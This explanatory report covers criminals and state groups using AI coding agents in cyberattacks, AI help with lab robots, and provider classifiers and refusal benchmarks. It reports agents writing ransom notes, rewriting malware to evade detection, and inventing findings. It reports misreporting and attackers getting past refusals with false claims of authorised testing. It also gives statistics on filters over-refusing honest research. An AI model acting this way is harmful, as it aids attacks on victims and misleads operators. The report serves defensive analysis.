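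Direct evidence about beginners is thinner. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a single researcher, with no hacking experience but a background in systems engineering, who used an AI system to solve four of five competition challenges. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several larger trials in biology. In one, AI made 57 novices about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks. In another, novices worked in a real laboratory, and AI did not significantly improve results on the main measure, though it helped modestly with some intermediate steps. The gap between answering a question and completing the job may be smaller in cybercrime, because it takes place on computers. But the denial-of-service operator had working software and nearly 2,000 devices, and still could not fix the tool without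 the model's help.

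## When the model runs the scripts it writes

The denial-of-service operator had to notice each fault, report it to the model and persuade the model to write a correction. A coding agent can do much of this alone, because it reads the output or error message from each script before it writes the next.

If a backup fails because the second machine is full, an agent can read the error, find another disk and try again, and the administrator may never learn of the problem. The agent can work around errors in the same way for someone who is using it to steal those files.

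An agent's ability to correct its own errors matters most in long jobs. Suppose a job needs ten scripts and each has an 80% chance of working the first time. The chance that all ten work is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the agent can try each script three times and the attempts are independent, each script works with probability 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and the job succeeds about 92% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because an agent may misunderstand a problem in the same way each time, and it must also notice when a script fails. But the user no longer needs the time or knowledge to find the fault.

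Providers can also see more of what happens with a coding agent than with a coding assistant. With an assistant, the provider receives the request and the script, but not the results when the user runs it. An agent sends the results back to the model, so the provider's records can show which machines the agent reached and what it found there. The records don't prove that the user lacked permission, but a claim to be testing security becomes hard to believe once the agent has collected patients' records and begun calculating a ransom for them.

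### Seventeen organisations and one operator

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a case in which a model ran the scripts it wrote. One criminal used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in an extortion campaign that potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal took medical and financial records and threatened to publish them, instead of locking the victims' files as ransomware does. The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000, although Anthropic also mentions demands above that range. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid.

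The operator gave the agent a file of standing instructions, describing preferred methods and claiming that the work was authorised security testing. The agent helped break into the networks, chose which data to take, studied the victims' finances to suggest a ransom amount, and wrote the ransom notes. The operator set the aim and presumably would have collected the money.

Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this type of activity and shared technical details with partners, but the operator already had the data by then.

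Anthropic has described this operator's role in two ways. In August 2025 it wrote that the model had made both tactical and strategic decisions. Three months later, its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) contrasted the espionage campaign with this earlier case, in which people had remained "very much in the loop". Both descriptions can be accurate, since a person can direct a campaign and leave many of the choices to an agent. The word "autonomous" therefore conveys little unless the writer specifies what is being measured.

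### The espionage campaign of 2025

The November report concerns a campaign by a group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The group had built software that split the operation into small technical jobs and passed them to several copies of Claude Code. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also claimed to work for security companies.

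People chose the targets and had to approve any break-in, the use of stolen passwords to reach further systems, and the final choice of which data to keep. In one of Anthropic's examples, the agents worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, the agents spent two to six hours extracting a database and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results. Overall, Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

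The length and intensity of the activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying the authorities and affected organisations. Its evidence suggests that the group had handed other teams continuing access to some networks. Victims still had to remove intruders from their networks themselves, because closing an account with an AI provider doesn't cut off access an intruder already has.

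The agents also made errors that the loop did not correct. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. An agent can read the error message when a script crashes, but it may get no such message when it wrongly reports success.

### What "80% to 90%" measures

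According to Check Point Research, part of a security company, independent researchers disputed the November report because it contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that defenders can look for in their own records. Without them, outsiders could not match the campaign to break-ins they had seen.

That is a fair criticism. Publishing the indicators could have helped to confirm that the intrusions took place and perhaps who was responsible, but not whether a person or a model chose each action. The evidence for that is mostly in Anthropic's logs, which an outside auditor would need to see.

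Anthropic based its estimate on the volume, speed and pattern of the requests. At the peak, the agents carried out several operations per second, which no person could do by hand. An ordinary script can work that fast too, so speed is good evidence of automation but weaker evidence that a model was making the decisions.

The percentage also depends on whether one counts actions, decisions or working time. In a hypothetical operation, agents might carry out 9,000 actions while a person makes ten decisions about whom to attack and what to steal. The model would have done 99.9% of the work by number of actions, but the person would have made nearly all the choices that determined who was harmed. Measured by working time, the person's share in both of Anthropic's examples was somewhere between 1% and 14%, while Anthropic puts people's share of the total effort at 10% to 20%.

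None of these figures measures how far the agents could have got alone. The operators had built the approval points into their system, and the models might have been able to continue without them. But agents that invented passwords might have wasted days on false leads if nobody had checked.

Anthropic had mixed incentives in publishing this report. The company advertised the power of its model and recommended AI to defenders, but it also admitted that spies had used the product in successful break-ins. Anthropic does not say how long the group had used Claude before the company detected the campaign.

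### Spies and data thieves in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of them. It chose the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical misuse, so they can't be used to estimate how common such operations are.

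One operation matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that investigators link to the Russian state. Anthropic found that the operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. That count includes organisations that appeared in planning and reconnaissance, though CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20.

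The confirmed losses were still serious. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used them to reach guests, and was particularly interested in people connected to Ukraine. Anthropic notes that Microsoft had published its own report on the hotel operation in July 2026, which independently supports that part of the account.

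AI agents built and maintained the group's tools, ran some of the commands on victims' systems and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the malware, agents rewrote it until it went undetected. People set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen, and otherwise stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' standing instructions. Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", this shifts the burden onto defenders, who may need longer to recognise a new version than the agents need to produce it. The argument is strongest for defences that rely on recognising known files.

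The second group of cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and entered an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate broke into a software supplier and extracted data from about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which keep users logged in, from over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all of that work.

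The operators gave the agents broad goals and often may not have understood the systems they were stealing from, but they still chose whether to sell the data or use it for extortion. Anthropic banned accounts, added detection measures and contacted authorities and victims. Some affiliates had run their agents on access keys stolen from other customers, which made the activity appear to come from those customers.

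Another of these break-ins went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The investigation of the 2025 espionage campaign took ten days. When an intruder uses an agent, the provider may see nearly everything the intruder does, but that protects the victim only if the provider acts within hours.

More autonomy did not always mean more harm. Anthropic writes that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step.

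### Malware that asks a model for commands

In all these cases, a person set an agent to work, but malicious software can also contact a model by itself from the victim's computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes the first malware the group had seen doing this in a live operation. Hackers backed by the Russian government had used the malware against Ukraine.

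The program posed as an image generator. In the background, it prompted a model for commands to list details of the computer and copy documents into one folder. It ran whatever commands the model returned and sent the results to the attackers.

An administrator might ask for the same commands to take an inventory or prepare a backup. The model received no stated purpose and no sign that the computer belonged to somebody else, so it had little reason to refuse. It was an open-weight coding model from Alibaba, a larger model from the same family as the one that Zhou and colleagues trained to refuse malicious requests more often. Better refusal training would probably not have helped. But the malware reached the model through an online service, whose operator could at least have cut off its access.

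Google listed five malware families with AI features, two of which were still experimental. One of these was supposed to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its code to avoid detection. Its developer had disabled the rewriting function, and the version Google examined could not compromise a device. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it.

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described another malware family that prompted Gemini to write part of its code. Google judged that the request was "not malicious in its own right" and was unlikely to look malicious to anyone who didn't know about the malware. A single developer or small group with modest skills seemed to be testing the idea. Google had not yet seen government-backed hackers achieve any breakthrough with AI.

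By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group had changed its assessment and wrote of a transition to "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported the first confirmed case in which criminals used AI to develop a working attack on a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. The criminals planned to use the attack widely, but their own errors probably interfered, and Google reported the flaw so the maker could fix it. UPI quoted Google as saying that newer AI-enabled malware signalled a shift toward "autonomous attack orchestration".

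By September, SecurityWeek was reporting that one Chinese group had experimented with an automated system for breaking into networks and working inside them. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* said the advantage was still mainly that attackers could finish the same tasks with less of their own time. On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompts to autonomous systems of several agents. Kidwai (2026), in *Google Issues Ominous Warning*, reported this under a headline about the arrival of "the era of autonomous attacks". This brought Google much closer to the position Anthropic took a year earlier. It makes the general account in the 2025 espionage report more plausible, but doesn't confirm the 80% to 90% figure.

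### An amateur and fourteen companies

The best public record of an inexperienced attacker using agents comes from OALABS, a malware research group that published its findings in June 2026. *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (Ahmed, 2026) brought them to a wider audience in August. OALABS had records of more than 1,000 sessions in which the attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to breach at least 14 companies.

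Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the attacker contributed little. He often gave vague instructions, and Claude worked out what to look for, wrote the code, tested it and collected the data. He usually overcame the agents' reluctance by claiming to do authorised security work. Ahmed compares this with an earlier case in which attackers stole data from the Mexican government after telling an AI model that they were looking for bugs in return for a reward.

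Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex one, or fewer than one block per 100 sessions. That figure probably understates the models' resistance, since it seems to exclude cases where an agent was merely reluctant. Most of the blocks came when the attacker asked how to profit from data the agents had already helped him steal. The models often recognised that a real security test would not include such a request, but he eventually got a list of suggestions.

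The attacker had put the agents on a server that belonged to somebody else, and he lost the use of it after the owner noticed. The owner copied the attacker's whole working folder and gave it to the researchers. The folder included a session in which he had asked Claude to improve his CV, with his full name and employment profile. In another session, he confirmed his home internet address. Nothing in the logs shows that he made any money.

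More experienced groups have exposed themselves in similar ways. An Iranian state-backed group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, and Google Threat Intelligence Group used the information to disrupt the campaign. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates left a server address and several passwords exposed. People who delegate work to an agent have to give it information, and they may not consider who else can read it. But Check Point Research found criminals on forums recommending that others run open-weight models on their own machines to avoid monitoring.

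Refusals had mixed results in Google's cases too. Gemini declined to help a China-linked group find weaknesses in a system the group had already compromised, then helped when the group said it was taking part in a security competition. *Cloud CISO Perspectives* reported that the group kept using that excuse for several weeks (Joyce, 2025). But Gemini did not comply when a different group based in China tried to develop forbidden capabilities, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group.

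### Whether the skill barrier has gone

In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". CyberScoop summarised the finding by saying that AI had removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. These claims differ because a capable criminal might now be able to match the scale of a state operation even if a beginner still could not.

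Anthropic's report describes two other relevant cases. A Chinese-speaking group used agents to search for unknown software flaws around the clock, and one of its projects yielded more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The group also took students' personal data from an education company. A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and published a service for looking up individuals by name. Anthropic disrupted both operations.

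| Operator | Background | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Skilled, with apparent links to the state | More than 20 organisations targeted |
| Chinese-speaking group | Several operators, including two computing students | About 50 organisations targeted |
| French-speaking activist | One person who built custom tools with AI | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
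| Attacker in the OALABS logs | Inexperienced, with vague instructions and basic mistakes | At least 14 companies breached |

The first two rows are weak evidence about beginners. One of the Chinese students had interned at a security company and was being considered for an offensive hacking job. The activist's case is better evidence that one person can now do a team's work, but someone working alone may still be highly skilled.

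Only the last row clearly involves someone with little ability, and it is evidence against the view that agents help only experts. Beginners on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied complained that they could not produce anything useful. Some may have been asking for code that they then had to run and fix themselves, which an agent would have done for them. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts also found only a weak link between a user's skill and the rest of the risk score.

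This is only one case, though, and the public accounts do not say how many companies he tried or how well protected the 14 were. The agents made up for his lack of technical skill but not for his poor judgement in leaving his name in the logs, and there is no sign that he was paid. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, human judgement also seemed to help inside a network.

Cost may matter more than skill. Anthropic argues that agents make each attack cheaper while leaving the possible gains much the same, so targets that used to be hardly worth attacking become profitable. For an attacker who wants money, an attempt pays if

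p × V > C

where p is the chance of being paid, V is the payment and C is the cost of the attempt. In an invented example, an attacker has a 2% chance of getting $10,000 from a small firm, so an attempt is worth $200 on average. If it takes $1,000 worth of skilled labour, the attacker will leave the firm alone. If an agent brings the cost down to $50, the firm becomes a target, although nobody has discovered a new method and the attacker may be no less skilled than before.

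A safeguard that cost this attacker another $200 in time and replacement accounts would make the attempt unprofitable again, even if a persistent person could still get past it. It would be less effective against a government that wants drone designs and can afford to keep trying.

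## Scripts that run laboratory robots

Scripts can control physical equipment as well as act on files, messages and networks. A liquid-handling robot, for example, moves measured amounts of liquid from one container to another. Its script sets how much to move, where to put it and how long to keep the mixture at a given temperature.

Doing this by hand takes practice. Olvera explains in *Tacit Knowledge* that the result depends on the position of the tool, the thickness of the liquid and the speed of the movement, and that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A robot can make the movements steadily, but somebody has to write its script, which takes programming skill and enough knowledge of biology to get the amounts right. A model that writes routine laboratory automation scripts therefore supplies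 part of the practical skill an experiment needs.

### Eight models and a robot

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can carry out practical steps in molecular biology, whereas many biology tests for AI models consist of questions. One of its three tasks is a dual-use design task. Most of the team work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and major AI developers already use the benchmark to test their models before release.

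In the robot task, an agent had to write a script for a common laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA using a standard, published technique. The agent could search the web and test its script in the manufacturer's simulator. A program then scored the script from 0 to 1 based on whether it used the right amounts and equipment and moved the liquids correctly. Each model made ten attempts.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues hired biologists who had both a doctorate or similar industry experience and at least two years of Python programming experience. The biologists had up to five hours for each task and could not use AI. Together they spent 175 hours on the three tasks.

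| Who wrote the robot script | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.73 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.51 |
| Human experts (nine people) | 0.20 |

Six of the eight models did at least as well, on average, as the best expert. Liu and colleagues found programming mistakes in several of the experts' submissions, and they suspect that early feedback would have raised the scores. A biologist who is bad at programming a robot may still be able to do the same work by hand. The comparison therefore shows that a laboratory with a robot may no longer need a programmer, but not that it no longer needs a biologist.

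GPT-5.4 was the only model that refused any of the robot attempts. It isn't surprising that the others refused none, because a robot script consists mostly of positions, amounts and times, and doesn't show what is in the containers. As with the backup script, refusing to write one would mostly obstruct people doing ordinary work.

### Three trials in a real laboratory

A script that passes in a simulator may still fail on a real machine, so in June 2025 the team had o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model then among the best at this task, write scripts for a real robot. The robot used a commercial kit and the harmless test DNA that came with it. All three trials produced the intended DNA, which the team confirmed by sequencing it.

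A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions and live photographs of the robot's work surface, and told it which containers held which materials and how concentrated the DNA was. The model worked out the amounts and wrote the script. When the script would not load, the assistant passed on the error message, and the model consistently fixed the error at the next attempt. The assistant then ran the script unchanged.

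A coding agent could now do some of the assistant's work, such as reading error messages. It could not have bought the kit, set up the robot or filled the containers. Three successes are also weak evidence that the method is reliable, since a method that worked half the time would succeed three times in a row one time in eight.

The model did better on the real robot than in simulation. Liu and colleagues think this was because it didn't always check its own work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory a person kept sending it the errors until the script ran. So part of the success came from that person, who needed little knowledge of biology to do this.

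Liu and colleagues write that such abilities lower the expertise barrier for misuse. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, a plainer account of the same work, cautions that the findings do not show that AI has definitively lowered the threshold for developing a biological weapon, because many technical and logistical barriers lie outside the test. Both statements can be true, since making one step easier helps little if another step still stops the project.

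### Why filters blocked more honest work than hidden hazards

If a robot script doesn't show what an experiment is for, a provider has to judge the project around it. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current systems do this. Fourteen specialists wrote 107 research tasks, most with data files attached. They adapted 61 routine tasks from published studies, including one that resembled work on antivenom and therefore named a toxin. The other 46 were fictional projects that read like normal research but concealed a hazard, which an agent could find only by analysing the data.

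The team tested 16 configurations, each pairing a model with software that lets it use files and tools. Every configuration attempted every task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than concealed hazards.

Most of the refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model had reasoned about the request. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself declined only 4%. The pattern of refusals suggests that the filters reacted mainly to wording. Scientists doing honest research on dangerous subjects use words such as "pathogen" freely, while the requests with concealed hazards were written to avoid them.

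Suppose a filter blocks every request that contains alarming vocabulary, and this vocabulary appears in half of the honest projects on toxins and viruses but only a tenth of the concealed hazards. The filter will block honest projects at five times the rate of hazardous ones. Making it more sensitive will catch more hazards but also block more antivenom research. Similarly, the configurations that refused more hazardous projects also refused more honest ones, with a correlation of 0.91, so they differed mostly in strictness and much less in how well they identified hazards.

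The benchmark's design contributes to this result. One set of tasks contains many words that trigger filters, the other set avoids them, and neither includes openly dangerous requests, which should be easier for a filter to catch. The refusal rates therefore don't show that filters do more harm than good in everyday use. Wintermute and colleagues also don't treat every refusal of a routine task as a mistake. A developer may choose to be stricter than the journals that published the original research, and an open chat assistant may need tighter limits than a service for verified scientists.

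As in the tests of coding agents, one false refusal can end a long job. If a filter wrongly blocked 5% of steps at random, an agent would complete a ten-step analysis only about 60% of the time.

Wintermute and colleagues also asked agents to judge whether each task was safe instead of carrying it out. An agent got credit for spotting a concealed hazard only if it named the right kind of risk. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok models correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazards, up from 13% when they were asked to do the work. But in one configuration, GPT-5.5 itself refused 20% of routine tasks, compared with 4% when doing the work. The filters had blocked so many requests that few judgements were left to study. Wintermute and colleagues expect screening to move towards agents that examine the biology itself. That seems right for hazards that only the data reveal, but these results don't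 yet show that such agents would avoid blocking honest researchers' work.

### Whether hands-on skill is still a barrier

Even a model that never refused would leave its user with a lot of work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that discussions of AI and biological weapons give written instructions too much weight. When a Soviet institute sent its instructions and samples for an anthrax weapon to a factory in Kazakhstan, the factory needed five years to produce it, including three to adapt the process to the site. Scientists from the institute had to work alongside the factory's staff. Some of the knowledge was spread across the team, so no single member could have written it down. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that a beginner cannot tell when a model's advice is wrong.

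*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the laboratory trial with novices mentioned earlier, seemed to support this view. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off. After eight weeks, 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without had completed the core tasks. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. So few people finished in either group that the main result is weak evidence. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only about a third of the time.

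The novices often failed because of bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made laboratory work look like the main obstacle. From the notebooks, Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of the 56 had started their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Counting only those 29, the success rate at the bench was 41% instead of 21%. They may have been the more capable participants, and more than half of them still failed. But choosing a plan can be done on a computer, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

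AI helped more in the other novice trial mentioned earlier, in which all the tasks were done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

"Tacit knowledge" also covers skills of very different difficulty. According to Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a beginner can learn to handle liquids accurately within days under supervision or weeks alone, but learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. Jia and colleagues believe the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is considering a whole weapons programme, including production and dispersal, for which basic skills would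 not be enough. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what an attacker would have to achieve.

None of these trials had a novice use a robot. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and had people do the work by hand, and they warn against applying their results to tools that automate it. The *ABC-Bench* trials used a robot, but in an already equipped laboratory and with a kit designed to work. An experiment that gave some novices a robot and a coding agent, and others only the agent, would show how much the robot makes up for novices' lack of skill.

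### Who runs the robots

Robots are likely to help some people much more than others. Olvera writes that experts have to calibrate an automated system for each new procedure. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that agents are good at directing structured, robot-run work but still struggle with manual technique and unexpected failures. It therefore identifies well-funded groups that can combine agents with suitable equipment as the main near-term concern, ahead of lone beginners.

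Researchers in Shanghai have built a more capable automated laboratory, AutoDNA, in which AI agents turn ordinary-language requests into molecular biology experiments and run the instruments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared the materials, restocked it and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations involved no work with cells or animals, and they don't show that a novice could do anything dangerous there. But a user who lacks the builders' expertise could still benefit from it.

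Commercial cloud laboratories offer remote customers a similar advantage. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) notes that somebody can design an experiment on a laptop in one country and have robots carry it out in another. If the laboratory accepts the order, the customer needs neither a robot nor manual dexterity, which weakens the argument that equipment is a barrier.

AutoDNA tests its agents' code in a simulation before running it. As Turner explains, this can catch an instruction to measure a sample that isn't in the instrument yet, but a dangerous experiment with no such errors would pass. Screening for misuse requires assessing the proposed work separately. The laboratory is better placed to do this than a provider that sees only the script, because the laboratory can find out who ordered the experiment and what is in the containers.

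## Classifiers, account monitoring and verified access

AI providers handle millions of requests, mostly from people they know little about, so they use classifiers to pick out the few that may be harmful. A cloud laboratory, by contrast, can ask customers who they are and what is in their containers.

### Where to set the threshold

A classifier scores each request, and the provider blocks those that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate requests. The table compares two thresholds for one hypothetical classifier, assuming that 1,000 in a million requests are harmful.

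| Result | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 200 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 9,990 of 999,000 (1%) | 999 of 999,000 (0.1%) |
| Share of blocks that are right | About 9% | About 44% |

Moving from the high threshold to the low one stops 150 more harmful requests and blocks 8,991 more legitimate ones. If H is the average damage from a harmful request that gets through and F is the cost of a wrongful block, the low threshold is better when

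150 × H > 8,991 × F

This means that blocking is worthwhile only if a missed request does at least about 60 times as much damage as a wrongful block. Few people would doubt that it does when the request could help someone shut down a power station. A missed request for a script that copies files probably does too little damage to justify blocking.

Customers may not tolerate many wrongful blocks. Cunningham and colleagues write that an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of real traffic and needed 23% more computing, which "limited the deployment viability". The low threshold in the example would block nearly three times that share.

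Using two classifiers in sequence can reduce the number of legitimate requests blocked. According to SC Media, Claude Fable 5 has a first check that monitors the model's internal activity and a second classifier that makes the final decision on flagged requests. OpenAI's system also has two stages. In the example, the first stage could use the low threshold and pass 10,940 requests to a slower classifier. If that classifier confirmed 90% of the harmful requests and cleared 95% of the legitimate ones, the system would block 855 harmful requests and about 500 legitimate ones, so 63% of its blocks would be right. The slower classifier would process only about 1% of the traffic, which keeps computing costs down. But 95% may be optimistic, because the legitimate requests that reach the second stage already looked suspicious to the first.

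### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic trained Fable 5's classifiers to sort computer-security requests into four categories, including the two mentioned earlier.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, denial-of-service attacks, removing stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual-use | Penetration tests, bug bounty work | Block until Anthropic has better access controls |
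| Low-risk dual-use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, IT administration, log analysis, responding to an attack | Allow |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly carry out some of the activities in the prohibited category, but it blocks these activities because they are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. For the high-risk category, Anthropic says that whether work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and what authorisation they have, and a classifier cannot check either of these.

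Prohibited activities include moving stolen data from its owner's devices to devices the owner does not control. The accounting firm's copying script would therefore be prohibited if a thief used it but benign if the firm's administrator did.

These classifiers do not cover web scraping, automated purchasing, or fraud that involves no malicious software. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the excluded activities and does not consider others harmful. If any classifier would have covered the bulk-mail platform in the Talos logs, it would probably have been a fraud classifier.

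### A wider safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this margin is much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. With a wide margin, a request has to look clearly safe to get through. The margin also limits the damage from many jailbreaks, because a person who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only requests that were unlikely to be harmful.

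In June 2026, days after the launch, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone until 1 July.

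Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the demonstration. The bypass therefore seems to have given attackers little extra capability, although this is Anthropic's assessment of its own product. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

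The industry had no agreed way to rate the severity of a safeguard bypass, so Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale from 0 to 4. The scale combines scores for how far a bypass takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily they can turn it into an attack and how easily they can find it. A bypass that gives attackers nothing new is rated 0, whatever its other scores, so its rating can change over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let attackers find the flaw before any other tool could would have been severe, but it would be rated 0 now that every scanner detects the flaw.

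Tests before release suggest that universal jailbreaks, which bypass safeguards broadly, are hard to find. Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding one for Fable 5, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief period of testing. Like OpenAI, Anthropic doubts that it can prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect people before they use one at scale.

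### Falling back to a weaker model

When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, a weaker model usually answers instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that blocked requests about offensive computer security currently go to Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. The conversation then stays with the weaker model unless the user switches back. The switch to the weaker model is automatic in Claude's apps, but programmers who connect their own software have to set it up. OpenAI's rerouting in early 2026 worked similarly.

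Falling back to a weaker model does less harm to a wrongly blocked user than a refusal, so it can justify a stricter threshold. If an answer from the weaker model harmed a legitimate user only a tenth as much as a refusal, the low threshold in the example would be worthwhile once a missed request did six times as much damage as a refusal, instead of 60 times. This assumes that the weaker model refuses to help misusers or isn't capable enough to help them much, but it may be just as useful to a thief who needs only an ordinary script.

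The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user didn't write can cause a block. Coding agents read a lot of such text. For example, if an administrator asks an agent to tidy up a folder that contains an old security report, the report might cause the conversation to switch models.

### What the published error rates mean

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct blocks and covers biology and attempts to copy the model's abilities as well as computer security, so it is not a false-alarm rate. It is also hard to compare with a rate per request. If each session had 20 requests and flags occurred at random, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. The rate also varies between users, and Anthropic tells people who use Fable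 models for routine security tasks to expect high fallback rates.

Anthropic later relaxed some of the safeguards. In August 2026 it moved the boundary of its biology classifier so that far fewer harmless requests would trigger it. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that users would see 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, and some would see roughly 60% fewer on computer security. One company founder told Axios that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

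A 60% fall could mean that the classifier had become more accurate or that Anthropic had raised the threshold. In the invented example, raising the threshold cuts total blocks by 84% but quadruples missed harmful requests. Judging the change would require both error rates.

In SecureBio's biology tests, the safeguarded version of GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, according to OpenAI. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% and allowed 99%. Astra therefore missed about half as many harmful requests but refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. These rates would be different in ordinary traffic, where most requests have nothing to do with biology.

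OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of computer security jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Some of that difference arises because attacking models wrote the prompts specifically to get past OpenAI's earlier models. The figures also leave out the classifiers. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and warned that they might interrupt work not obviously related to security.

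### Monitoring accounts

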